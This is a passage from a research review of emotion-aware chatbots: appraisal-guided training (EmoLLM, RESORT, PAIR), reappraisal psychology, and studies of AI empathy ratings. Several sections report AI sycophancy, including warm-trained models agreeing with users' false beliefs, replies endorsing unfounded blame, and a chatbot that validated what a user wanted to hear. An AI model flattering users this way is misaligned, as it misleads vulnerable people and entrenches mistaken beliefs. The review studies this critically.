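| Factual accuracy | EmpatheticDialogues | Technical support | Medical consultation | Paper reviews |
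|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 73.4% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| After the first stage | 72.3% | 87.5% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| Full EmoLLM | 80.3% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 86.7% |

Reinforcement learning more than reversed the increase in factual errors, unsurprisingly, since it rewarded factual reliability. Someone who copied only the first stage, which is cheaper and simpler, could end up with a medical assistant that reasons about patients' appraisals but has a factual error rate 11 percentage points higher.

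### A user who goes along with any guess

All these scores come from simulated users and model judges. EmoLLM was trained with the same user simulator that later tested it, so it could have learned which replies that simulator responds to well. GPT-5 mini also wrote the examples for the first training stage, judged the replies in the second and condensed the test conversations into scenarios. If GPT-5 mini favours certain sympathetic phrasing, EmoLLM had more opportunity to learn it than most of its rivals did.

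The scenarios cause a more specific problem for a theory about appraisals. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the user feels "emotionally overloaded and drained" and opens by saying that everything has piled up at once. The description does not specify whom the user blames or what they think they can change. If EmoLLM guesses that the user blames an employer, the simulator can simply agree and carry on as that kind of user. A real Ben would know at once that he was not angry with his manager, but the simulator has no fixed profile to compare the guess with, so the guess can hardly be wrong.

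Simulated users may also be easy to comfort. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *EmoTrace* that help-seekers in artificial counselling conversations tend to be emotionally stable and readily go along with the counsellor. EmoLLM's simulated users may be harder to comfort, but the original Qwen3-8B already succeeded with them 88.7% of the time, in about three turns.

Human rankings provide some evidence beyond the simulator. In an internal check that Zhang and colleagues describe as supplementary, people ranked conversations from three systems without knowing which was which. Across 25 EmpatheticDialogues scenarios, EmoLLM had an average rank of 1.47, compared with 2.01 for a model trained on replies alone and 2.52 for the original. This makes it more likely that the full system writes better replies, but the check did not include the version without the graph, so it does not show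 whether the graph was responsible. Repeating the training with Llama 3.1 8B raised appropriateness on EmpatheticDialogues from 3.21 to 4.45, but this result has the same limitation.

### The missing control

To test whether appraisals improve replies, researchers need to compare an appraisal scaffold with an equally long reasoning format that contains no appraisals. Without this comparison, they can't tell whether a gain came from the appraisals or from having the model write something before it answers.

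In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write about context, cognition, emotion and a support plan before replying. The share of replies whose strategies exactly matched a human supporter's rose from 23.6% to 29.7% in one design and from 25.0% to 29.6% in the other. Llama learned from reasoning written by four larger models, so it may have benefited from their general skill. The study also didn't test an equally long alternative to this reasoning.

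Reasoning before replying does not always help, either. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) compared therapy models trained to do this with models that were not. The best models, trained to prefer better replies over worse ones, scored 5.68 for empathy with reasoning and 5.76 without, but the difference was not significant. The weakest models, trained only to imitate examples, gained 0.35 points from reasoning. Inferring appraisals before replying may therefore help a weak model for reasons unrelated to the appraisals, and may not help a strong model because its replies are already good.

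A suitable control for EmoLLM would keep five of the six steps and replace only the appraisals. For Ben, the two formats could look like this:

| Step | Appraisal format | Control format |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | His trainee got the job | His trainee got the job |
| Needs | To feel good at his work again | To feel good at his work again |
| Third step | He holds himself responsible, thinks the decision was fair and cannot undo it | He works somewhere with managers and trainees, and the decision was recent |
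| Emotion, strategy and reply | The model fills these in | The model fills these in |

Both versions would need the same training examples except for the third step, the same number of attempts at each reply and the same rewards, with the judge scoring the third step for relevance in both. The test users would need fixed appraisals, ideally from real people who had rated their own. If those people preferred the appraisal version's replies, the improvement would be due to the appraisals.

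Researchers could also keep the format the same and apply Sun and colleagues' swap to whole replies. They would replace the appraisals the model wrote for Ben with Anna's, then check whether the reply now addresses the manager's unfairness.

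## When should a reply try to change the user's appraisal?

There is good reason to offer users another appraisal when theirs goes well beyond the evidence, or when they cannot change the situation but could honestly see it differently. There is less reason when the situation really is bad and they can still act. Researchers can measure how often models acknowledge, accept or challenge an appraisal, but they know much less about when models should do each.

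### Three things a reply can do

Suppose a user writes, "My friend hasn't answered for two days, so she must hate me." The two days of silence are a fact. The hatred is an appraisal of what the silence means, and a reply can treat it in three ways:

| Act | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Show that one understands the appraisal | "Two days is a long time to wait when you're afraid she's turned against you." |
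| Agree with it | "You deserve better. Someone who cared about you would have answered by now." |
| Offer another | "She might be ill or swamped at work. Has she ever gone quiet like this before?" |

The reply that agrees with the user is arguably the kindest in tone, which makes the agreement easy to miss. It states that the friend doesn't care, though neither the user nor the model knows whether that's true.

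Offering another appraisal can also be a mistake. If the two friends had a fight on Saturday, the user may have good reason to think her friend is angry, and if the model suggested that the friend had a busy week, it would seem not to have been listening. The user doesn't say whether they fought, so the model should probably ask what happened before the silence.

### When reappraisal helps

People can reappraise a situation without disputing the facts. The user could decide that her friend is probably ill, but she could also realize that she can ring her and ask, which raises her coping potential. Similarly, a reply can, without pretending that Anna's manager was fair, remind her that she can appeal.

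On average, people feel better after reappraising, and those who do it habitually tend to have better psychological health. The review *Flexible Emotion Regulation* describes the effects as small to medium. In *Reappraisal Reconsidered*, Ford and Troy (2019) point out two problems that can't be seen in these averages.

People often try to reappraise and fail. In laboratory studies, between a third and a half of participants felt worse after trying it than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried reappraisal during the most stressful event of their day rated their success below the midpoint of the scale. Reappraisal also works less well in more intense situations, so a model has some reason to hold back from encouraging it when a user is very upset.

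Reappraisal can also do harm even when it succeeds, because unpleasant emotions push people to act. Participants who used it to calm themselves during an economic game accepted more unfair offers. People who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship. In a laboratory study and a later study of daily life, reappraisal was associated with worse psychological health when people faced stress they could do something about.

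Trying to fix the problem has the opposite pattern. According to Troy, Willroth and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Resilience*, people who try to fix adversity they can't control report more psychological symptoms than people who try when they have some control. If Anna can still appeal, telling her that losing the promotion may be for the best could lead her to miss her chance at the job. The same thought might help Ben, who can't undo the decision.

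Much of the evidence on health is correlational, and poor health may make reappraisal harder. These studies also mostly concern people who reappraise on their own. A user who gets a new interpretation from a chatbot may reject it or feel judged.

### RESORT: instructions for changing appraisals

The first main attempt to have language models offer reappraisals based on appraisal theory came from Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*. Their framework, RESORT, covers six appraisal dimensions. For each one, psychologists wrote a page of guidance, which the model receives as part of its prompt. The guidance has the model help the person reconsider:

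- whether they deserve the blame or credit for what happened;
- what abilities and support they have for dealing with it;
- whether it deserves so much of their attention;
- whether they can cope with it emotionally;
- which parts they can control, and which they should step back from;
- whether it really conflicts with their values, or whether they may have misunderstood someone.

The guidance on control fits the psychological findings fairly well, because it directs people towards what they can change. But RESORT has no dimension for another person's responsibility or for fairness, which are Anna's main appraisals. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Betty, who blames her former partner entirely for their breakup and thinks she was treated unfairly. They suggest telling her that the breakup could be an opportunity for reflection and growth, but this avoids her complaint if she is right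 about her partner.

Zhan and colleagues tested three models on Reddit posts about anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19. Four psychologists with a master's degree or doctorate rated the replies, with two rating each reply. They scored empathy from 1 to 5 and adherence to the RESORT guidance from 1 to 10. The table compares a generic request to help the person reappraise with the same request plus guidance on one dimension.

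| Source of the reply | Adherence: generic | Adherence: guided | Empathy: generic | Empathy: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.88 | 7.31 | 3.31 | 3.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.25 | 7.81 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.36 | 6.50 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Psychology doctoral student | 5.79 | – | 3.79 | – |
| Top-voted Reddit comment | 2.75 | – | 2.00 | – |

The large gains in adherence are partly circular, since the psychologists scored replies against instructions that only the guided models had seen. The gains in empathy are a better test, but smaller. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral improved by about half a point, while Llama 2 got slightly worse. In another version, the models revised a single reply using all six pages of guidance in turn, and empathy rose by 0.24 to 0.85 points for all three. These replies also tended to be longer, which may have raised their scores.

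Zhan and colleagues report that many of the gains are statistically significant, but they compared the guided replies with a different baseline, in which a model revised its own reply without guidance. That revision had lowered the empathy scores of all three models, which made this baseline easier to beat. The samples were also small. The psychologists rated 184 model replies from 24 combinations of model and method, or about eight per combination.

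RESORT also tests whether stating the user's appraisals first helps. When the models already had guidance on one dimension, adding this step changed adherence by only about 0.2 points, up or down. With all six pages of guidance, it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 7.81 to 8.31 but lowered Mistral's from 7.43 to 5.71. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from advice about what to do with an appraisal, and much less from naming it.

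The psychologists judged 39% of the top-voted Reddit comments harmful, compared with about 2% of the models' replies. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to what a clinician would approve of. But nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they thought of either kind of reply.

### Agreement that readers miss

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the difference between comfort and agreement. Its rubric has nine behaviours in three groups, which correspond roughly to the three replies about the silent friend. A rater marks whether each behaviour is present and, if so, scores its strength from 1 to 4.

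| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies containing each |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating the emotion, calming the person, affirming their worth | 80–93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology, disputing the user's view of who is to blame | 68–85% |
| Endorse | Stating the user's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing about blame, intensifying the emotion | 19–40% |

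The percentages come from 8,930 replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to about 3,000 Reddit posts. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies. Half of the posts came from forums for venting. The model offered another perspective in most of its first replies, though many of the posters were probably not looking for one.

GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made it more comforting. As a therapist it also reframed more and endorsed less, while as a friend it did the reverse. These shifts were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Across all replies, comfort and endorsement were almost unrelated (correlation .04), so the model did not need to agree with people to comfort them.

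Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults and two clinically trained annotators to apply the rubric to some of the replies. Both annotators found the same 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of the lay raters noticed only 18 of them. The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A developer who relied on helpfulness ratings could therefore make a model agree with users more often without noticing.

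The lay raters read replies to strangers' posts, so their ratings don't measure the preferences of people seeking support for themselves. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other on endorsement (kappa = .40).

The rubric records whether a reply agrees with the user, not whether the user is right. Telling Anna that her manager was wrong to break his promise counts as endorsement. Telling Ben that he did nothing wrong counts as reframing, even if he has been coasting for years. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly. So a low endorsement score alone is not a sign of quality.

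People may find agreement most appealing in conflicts in personal relationships, where a model usually hears only one side. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They found the critical replies least warm, but beyond a certain point more validation did not make a reply seem warmer. Only in relationship conflicts did warmth rise again for the most flattering replies.

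### Training for warmth

A model that comforts too readily may also accept plainly false beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. The rewriting instructions, given in a 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, include reassuring users and validating their feelings. They then trained the five models on the rewritten conversations and asked them factual and medical questions.

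The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

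The figures come from separate statistical models, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little. Sadness clearly made the problem worse, while anger and happiness did not. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, but the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

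Unlike these questions, "she must hate me" has no known answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also side with users too often when giving personal advice. Strengthening the "loving" vector in Claude had a similar effect on its replies to the user who believed in prophetic paintings.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026) disputed the explanation. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Training on the warm replies did not reduce accuracy more than training on the originals. On the three sets of factual and medical questions that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points with the warm replies and 6.3 points with the original ones.

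Both results may be right. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations, so the training itself could have done more harm. A terse, factual style might also protect accuracy, so the cold rewriting was not a neutral control. Training a large model on the unaltered conversations would help settle the matter, but neither group did that.

Shi and colleagues' other results give less support to the claim in their title. When they trained the models on a smaller dataset that resembled the tests more closely, warm training left factual accuracy nearly unchanged, but all three models became more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and their honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points. Models trained to match their tone to the task, such as by replying firmly to users seeking agreement and warmly to people in distress, did better on honesty. Their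 scores fell by 6 and 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. This part of the study had no neutral control, so it does not prove that warmth caused the losses.

We can't conclude much from their test of sycophancy, because the models sided with the user more than 90% of the time both before and after training. The effect of expressed emotion is also unclear. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to the questions, honesty improved in all six versions of the models they tested, while accuracy on a test of medical reasoning fell in five. Untrained Llama sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question.

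### Too soon, or never

One reason not to reframe early is that it can make the user feel dismissed. RESORT's psychologists gave low empathy scores to replies that failed to validate the person's emotions or sounded blunt. "She might just be busy" can easily sound like "you're being silly". The harm may be greater when the grievance is real. Ford and Troy cite a study in which frequent reappraisal was associated with more depressive symptoms among Latino people who saw a lot of racial oppression around them. They speculate that reappraising may have invalidated these people's experience.

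Offering a reappraisal also raises a question of consent, because it is an attempt to change what someone believes, and a person who is venting has not asked for that. A friend who does it is one voice among several, but a popular chatbot could steer many people towards the same interpretation.

Constant validation, however, could entrench a mistaken belief. Chi and colleagues compare it to co-rumination, in which friends supportively discuss a problem over and over and feel worse. If a chatbot agrees three evenings in a row that the silent friend is cruel, the user might end the friendship when the friend hadn't replied only because their phone was broken. This is plausible, but Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and did not track whether anyone's beliefs hardened over time.

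*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a link between how empathetic and how sycophantic a model seems, and warns that adding empathy alone won't solve the problem. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that the two can look alike, and that context determines which one helps. A test can still separate them. *FIGS* (2026) uses 50 pairs of model-written replies. Both replies in a pair have the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion the facts support and the other agrees with the user regardless. A good measure of sycophancy should score the two replies differently, while a measure of warmth should score them about the same.

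The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both can accept a reply that acknowledges the user's fear and leaves its cause open. A model can then ask, "Do you want to think through what else it could be, or would you rather just talk about it?" This takes one extra turn and lets the user choose. Waiting makes less sense when a false belief is dangerous, as when a user is about to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

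Studies can inform several of these choices. They suggest that comfort doesn't require agreement, that lay ratings are a poor way to detect it, and that reappraisal is riskier when the person could change the situation. They can't determine how sure a model should be before it contradicts someone, or how much accuracy it should give up for a user's peace of mind. Ben might want to keep his harsh judgment of himself because it is finally making him work harder. An experiment could show whether a gentler view would make him feel better, but it's up to him whether to adopt it.

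## Do people benefit from replies guided by appraisals?

People may benefit, but the evidence does not yet show that the appraisals are the reason. In the most relevant study, 19 people used a chatbot that reasoned about their appraisals for two weeks, and on average they felt a little better after each conversation. They all used the same chatbot, so a version without appraisals might have done just as well. People also rate replies from ordinary language models highly, so appraisal guidance has a high standard to beat.

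### Four kinds of success

Suppose Ben tells a chatbot about the promotion and it replies. The reply could succeed in four ways:

| Outcome | Who can report it | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| A rater finds the reply empathetic | Anyone who reads it | A stranger calls it warm and thoughtful |
| The user feels understood | Ben, after reading it | He thinks, "Yes, that's what bothers me" |
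| The user's emotion changes | Ben, before and after | He feels less ashamed than he did ten minutes ago |
| The user is better off later | Ben, weeks or months afterwards | He likes his work again |

A reply can achieve one of these without the others. A stranger might find "You deserved that job" kind, but Ben thinks his trainee deserved it and would feel misunderstood. He could also feel fully understood but stay just as ashamed, or feel better tonight but be just as unhappy at work next month.

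### Scores that leave out the user

Developers often score replies without asking a user anything. One method compares the model's reply with a reference reply written by a person. BLEU, a measure that researchers devised for machine translation, does this by counting the words and short phrases that the two have in common. Suppose the reference reply to Ben is "I'm sorry, that must have hurt a lot", and two models answer:

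- "I'm sorry, that must have been your manager's fault."
- "Ouch. It stings more when you blame yourself."

The reply about the manager misreads Ben, but BLEU would score it higher because it shares its first five words with the reference, while the reply about self-blame shares none.

A model judge can recognise that two differently worded replies mean the same thing, but it also evaluates only text. At best, it predicts how a human rater would score the reply. EmoLLM's high success rates, for example, came from a model judge and simulated users, so they don't measure changes in real people's distress.

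Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose that every test of a social ability come with a "Theory Trace Card", a short form recording which theory the test relies on, which parts of the ability it covers, how it scores them and what conclusions the scores can support. They filled one in for EmpatheticDialogues, choosing Wondra and Ellsworth's appraisal theory of empathy as the closest match. In their summary, the theory's three components are appraising the other person's situation, feeling a vicarious emotion, and compassion. According to the card, the benchmark tests appraisal and compassion but not vicarious emotion.

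The limitations listed on the card matter more than that omission, since a chatbot does not need to feel anything to be useful. The conversations are short, contain no overlapping emotions, and leave out tone of voice. The scores come from similarity measures such as BLEU and from raters who judge how appropriate and empathetic a reply seems, so they do not measure how the person with the problem felt after reading it.

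According to the card, a good score supports a claim of cognitive empathy. Even this seems generous, since a model can write a suitable reply without inferring the speaker's appraisals. Tests in which a model only names an emotion cover even less of empathy. On another card, for an invented test of this kind, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues use a theory that divides empathy into sharing feelings, keeping one's own feelings apart from the other person's, taking their perspective, and regulating emotion. Of these four parts, the test measures only perspective taking.

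They illustrate the danger with Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorder Association introduced to support vulnerable people. The association withdrew it in May 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight and cutting calories. A high score for recognising emotions would not have ruled out such advice.

### Asking the user after every reply

The most direct way to find out whether users feel understood is to ask them. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, had 109 office and other information workers hold 695 conversations with general-purpose language models and rate both the individual replies and the whole conversation. The study divides perceived empathy into seven dimensions:

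- understanding the user's emotions;
- understanding the user's perspective;
- responding appropriately;
- showing a wish to help;
- showing interest;
- keeping track of what the user has said;
- taking the user's wider circumstances into account.

The dimension closest to appraisals is understanding the user's perspective, including the reasons for their feelings. Users particularly valued this understanding and replies tailored to them. This is encouraging for appraisal guidance because it shows that people want a chatbot to understand their reasons, but it doesn't show that listing appraisals in the prompt would achieve this.

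Users gave much lower overall ratings to conversations in which they had rated a single reply "poor". If the poor reply caused the lower rating, one confident wrong guess about whom Ben blames could outweigh several good replies. Causation could also run the other way, because a user who is already annoyed may judge the next reply more harshly.

Users also differed in how much empathy they wanted. People who habitually reappraise their own emotions wanted less when they discussed personal or work problems. Other users' explanations revealed expectations they had never mentioned to the model.

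These unstated expectations make it hard for a language model to judge replies in the user's place. When Suh and colleagues had a model predict users' ratings on a five-level scale, it chose the right level 48.7% of the time, and its ratings had a rank correlation of .37 with the users' own. They call this encouraging, and it may be for a first attempt, but a developer who relied on such a judge would often get users' ratings wrong.

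### PAIR's four prompts

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, tested appraisal prompts on written events and then gave people a chatbot built on the best ones. They call the chatbot PAIR. For the written events, they compared four prompts, all using Claude Opus 4.8:

- **Baseline:** the model infers the person's emotion directly, with no instructions on how to reason.
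- **Appraisal:** the model works out what the situation means to the person, what they wanted and expected, and how the event departed from that. It then considers goal relevance, goal congruence, coping potential, agency and novelty before reaching an answer.
- **Neuroscience:** the model considers what would catch the person's attention, which memories it would bring up, and how they would evaluate and regulate their response.
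- **Combined:** the model uses both the appraisal and the neuroscience steps.

Three researchers each contributed ten real events from their own lives or the lives of people close to them. The same three then compared the models' answers in pairs, without being told which prompt had produced each answer. They ranked all four prompts for each event, giving 90 rankings in total.

| Prompt | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank (1 is best) |
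|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | 39 | 6 | 1.91 |
| Combined | 34 | 17 | 2.09 |
| Neuroscience | 13 | 14 | 2.73 |
| Baseline | 4 | 53 | 3.27 |

Adding structure helped, and the two prompts with detailed appraisal steps did best. The appraisal prompt also beat the neuroscience prompt in 76% of their direct comparisons. Both prompts make the model reason in steps, so this comparison partly provides the control that the EmoLLM experiments lacked. The control is imperfect because the neuroscience prompt also includes an appraisal stage. Raters also found the neuroscience prompt's analyses mechanical and remote from how people describe their feelings, so they may have disliked the language more than the conclusions.

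Raters preferred the more structured combined prompt mainly for complicated events. They chose the appraisal prompt for 14 of the 17 events with a single trigger, and the combined prompt for 12 of the 13 in which several events or feelings interacted. Overall, they preferred each prompt for 15 of the 30 events. The combined prompt tended to produce unsupported links to the person's past on simple events, while replies from the appraisal prompt often left out bodily sensations and mixed feelings on complicated ones.

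The raters were three researchers, not users, and for many of the events they were judging someone else's experience. They could also read the model's reasoning, which might have revealed the prompt. The rule about simple and complicated events comes from the same 30 events it describes, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

### Two weeks with PAIR

The finished chatbot used the appraisal prompt for simple events and the combined prompt for complicated ones. It then chose among four kinds of help: changing the situation, shifting attention, reappraising, or managing the emotional response, for example by breathing slowly. In each conversation it asked about the event, acknowledged the user's feelings and suggested a next step. It also had an avatar, a voice, a profile of the user from an interview, and a memory of earlier sessions.

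Quan and colleagues recruited 24 adults in the United States, of whom 19 completed the 14 days. They were 18 to 33 years old, and none was in psychological or psychiatric treatment. They completed 1,093 sessions, with a median length of under three minutes. In each session, they described an event, rated from 1 to 9 how pleasant, activated and in control they felt, talked to PAIR, and rated themselves again. The study had no comparison group.

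| How the user felt at the start | Change in pleasantness | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious or agitated | +1.88 | −0.55 |
| Dejected or flat | +1.21 | +0.78 |
| Excited or energised | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Calm or content | +0.30 | +0.91 |
| All sessions | +0.53 | +0.33 |

Users' sense of control also rose, by 0.47 points on average. Anxious people calmed down and dejected people became livelier, which seems sensible, but part of this pattern would appear without any chatbot. Ratings fluctuate, so someone who gives an unusually low rating will probably give a higher one next time. In the same way, pleasantness fell slightly (−0.11) in sessions that began at 7 or above.

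Fluctuation is a poorer explanation for the average rise across all sessions. The rise could come from PAIR's replies, but also from putting the event into words, taking a short break in the day, or wanting to be polite about the researchers' chatbot. Quan and colleagues suggest a comparison with unguided journaling, which would help separate these explanations.

### Feeling understood without an accurate guess

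PAIR estimated the pleasantness of users' feelings fairly well, with an average error of 1.20 points compared with the users' own ratings. The same model without the appraisal scaffold had an average error of 1.33, so the error was about 10% smaller with the scaffold. A program that used a list of emotional words had an average error of 1.68. The comparison between the two versions of the model is fair only if both had the user's profile, memory and example ratings, because these could improve the estimates by themselves.

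The comparison also covers only pleasantness, which models already judge better than they judge most other appraisals. Users did not report whom they held responsible, so the study doesn't show whether the scaffold helped PAIR distinguish users like Anna from users like Ben.

Users rated how well PAIR understood them at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but these ratings were almost unrelated to the accuracy of its estimates. For pleasantness, the correlation between users' ratings and the size of PAIR's error was −.01. Since 96% of the ratings were 5 or higher, a weak relationship would have been hard to detect. Users also never saw the numerical estimates, so they were judging the conversation, and 14 of the 19 said that PAIR's follow-up questions helped it reach an accurate interpretation. A chatbot may therefore make people feel understood by asking good questions and acknowledging the answers,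 even if its first estimate is poor.

Obvious misunderstandings did seem to matter. Users wrote corrections in 4% of sessions. Pleasantness fell by 0.27 points in those sessions and rose by 0.56 in the others. Of the 37 corrections that identified a fault in PAIR, 15 were about the emotion or its strength, and the rest were about the situation, PAIR's memory, or the kind of help the user wanted.

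Eight users said that PAIR recognised the general feeling but misjudged its intensity. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Another began softening her wording so that PAIR would not exaggerate. Sun and colleagues had noticed similar exaggeration when models explained people's appraisals.

### Can the appraisals take the credit?

PAIR's design cannot show whether appraisals caused any benefit, because every user had an appraisal scaffold in every session, along with the memory, questions, suggestions and avatar. Even if the conversations caused the whole improvement, any of these features could have been responsible.

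Quan and colleagues also found no reliable difference among the four types of help PAIR offered. Pleasantness rose by 0.59 points after PAIR offered reappraisal, for example, and by 0.67 after it suggested changing the situation. But PAIR chose the type to suit the user's state, so this was not a fair comparison.

A small change would have made the study much more informative. For each session, the researchers could have randomly chosen whether PAIR used the appraisal scaffold or the baseline prompt, and kept everything else the same. In sessions that began with low pleasantness, the changes had a standard deviation of 1.46 points. With that much variation, about 1,090 sessions split evenly between the two versions would usually be enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a point, roughly half of PAIR's average improvement. PAIR's memory could carry information from one kind of session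 into the other, so the researchers would need to keep separate memories or assign each user to only one version.

The study offers little evidence on whether users were better off later. In evening check-ins, 24 of 44 answers described trying a suggestion with a good result, such as getting rid of a headache by taking a break from the screen. Average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. But Quan and colleagues did not measure general well-being before and after the two weeks. One user came to doubt behaviour that PAIR had affirmed, and described its replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear".

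### What models can do without appraisal guidance

Appraisal guidance is worth adding only if it makes a model's replies better than the ones the same model writes without it. Outperforming human replies is weak evidence that the guidance helps, because the model's ordinary replies often do that already.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They found AI replies more compassionate than selected human replies, including those from trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each one. In two experiments by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), with 641 and 500 participants, people rated model-written relationship advice higher on overall quality and cognitive empathy. These are ratings of a text, and Gueorguieva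 and colleagues suggest that replies might be rated highly because they follow a familiar template.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and randomly received a human or an AI reply. The AI replies made them feel more heard and understood than the human replies did. So ordinary models can already help users feel understood, at least in a single reply.

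These replies can also change how people feel. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) summarises five studies, published in the journal *Emotion*, with 1,233 participants. The researchers compared messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with human-written messages for everyday scenarios, such as being passed over for a promotion. Participants did not know whether a person or a model had written each message.

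In situations involving anger and fear, participants found the models' messages more supportive and felt more positive after them. For sadness, the two did equally well. An earlier preprint, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, describes four of the studies:

| Participants | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 279 | The strategies in the messages | Models mostly used the same strategies as people |
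| 309 | Emotional improvement and supportiveness | Models' messages did better on both |
| 196 | Whether validating the emotion explained the advantage | It did not |
| 188 | Whether specific, practical suggestions explained it | They were a key factor |

Neither the university's summary nor the preprint's abstract gives effect sizes, so the models' advantage could be large or barely noticeable.

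The most interesting result for appraisal theory is that specific practical suggestions improved people's emotions whether a person or a model had written them, while adding or removing a sentence such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" made no difference to how helpful the messages were. The suggestions might work by raising coping potential, which would fit the theory, but that is a guess. A model can also offer them without inferring whom the user blames. For Anna, "Ask for the reasons in writing before you appeal" would be useful advice even if the model had not worked out her appraisal profile.

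Practical advice does not suit everyone, though. Some of PAIR's users only wanted it to listen, and one found solutions overwhelming. Replies guided by appraisals could work better than ordinary ones here if the appraisals helped a model choose the right step, or recognise that the user would not benefit from one.

Part of a chatbot's benefit may not depend on what it infers. Across six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative judgment less after receiving support from AI than from a human, which in turn improved measures of well-being. Ben might find it easier to admit to a chatbot that he has been coasting, even if its reply is ordinary.

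### High ratings, but people choose people

People may rate AI replies highly without wanting them. To test this, Wenger and colleagues' first study asked 152 people to imagine themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father has died. For each situation, participants picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They then read and rated a reply that actually came from that source, either one of five undergraduates or GPT-4o.

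The next two studies had 196 and 195 students. One of them used better human replies, including some from crisis responders. In a fourth study, participants described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them. *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, a preprint of the paper with 691 participants, reports that participants chose human empathy in about 60% of trials. *The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, reports 57% to 62%, depending on the study. When participants chose AI, they rated its replies as higher in quality and better at making them feel heard.

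The researchers call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for humans is moderate, since people still chose AI about four times in ten. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have picked AI for the situations that suited it, which could have raised its ratings. But the experiment that assigned replies at random also favoured AI, so those choices probably don't explain the whole difference.

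Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Joshua Wenger says it is unclear whether they meant this literally. Daryl Cameron says that frequent users of AI were no more likely to choose it, and that people might accept a less skilful reply from a friend who knows them. The human replies in these studies came from strangers, so people could have a stronger preference for replies from friends.

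People also rate a reply lower when they know it comes from AI, but the effect depends on the kind of empathy the reply expresses. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, who rated identical replies as more supportive when they believed a human had written them. According to a summary by Harvard's D3 institute, the AI label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that expressed cognitive empathy, but it lowered ratings of replies that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them.

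This is one of the better arguments for appraisal guidance. Working out that Ben blames himself is cognitive empathy, which people seem willing to accept from a machine. They may mind less that they are talking to a chatbot if it shows it has understood his reasons than if it says its heart aches for him.

### Better off later

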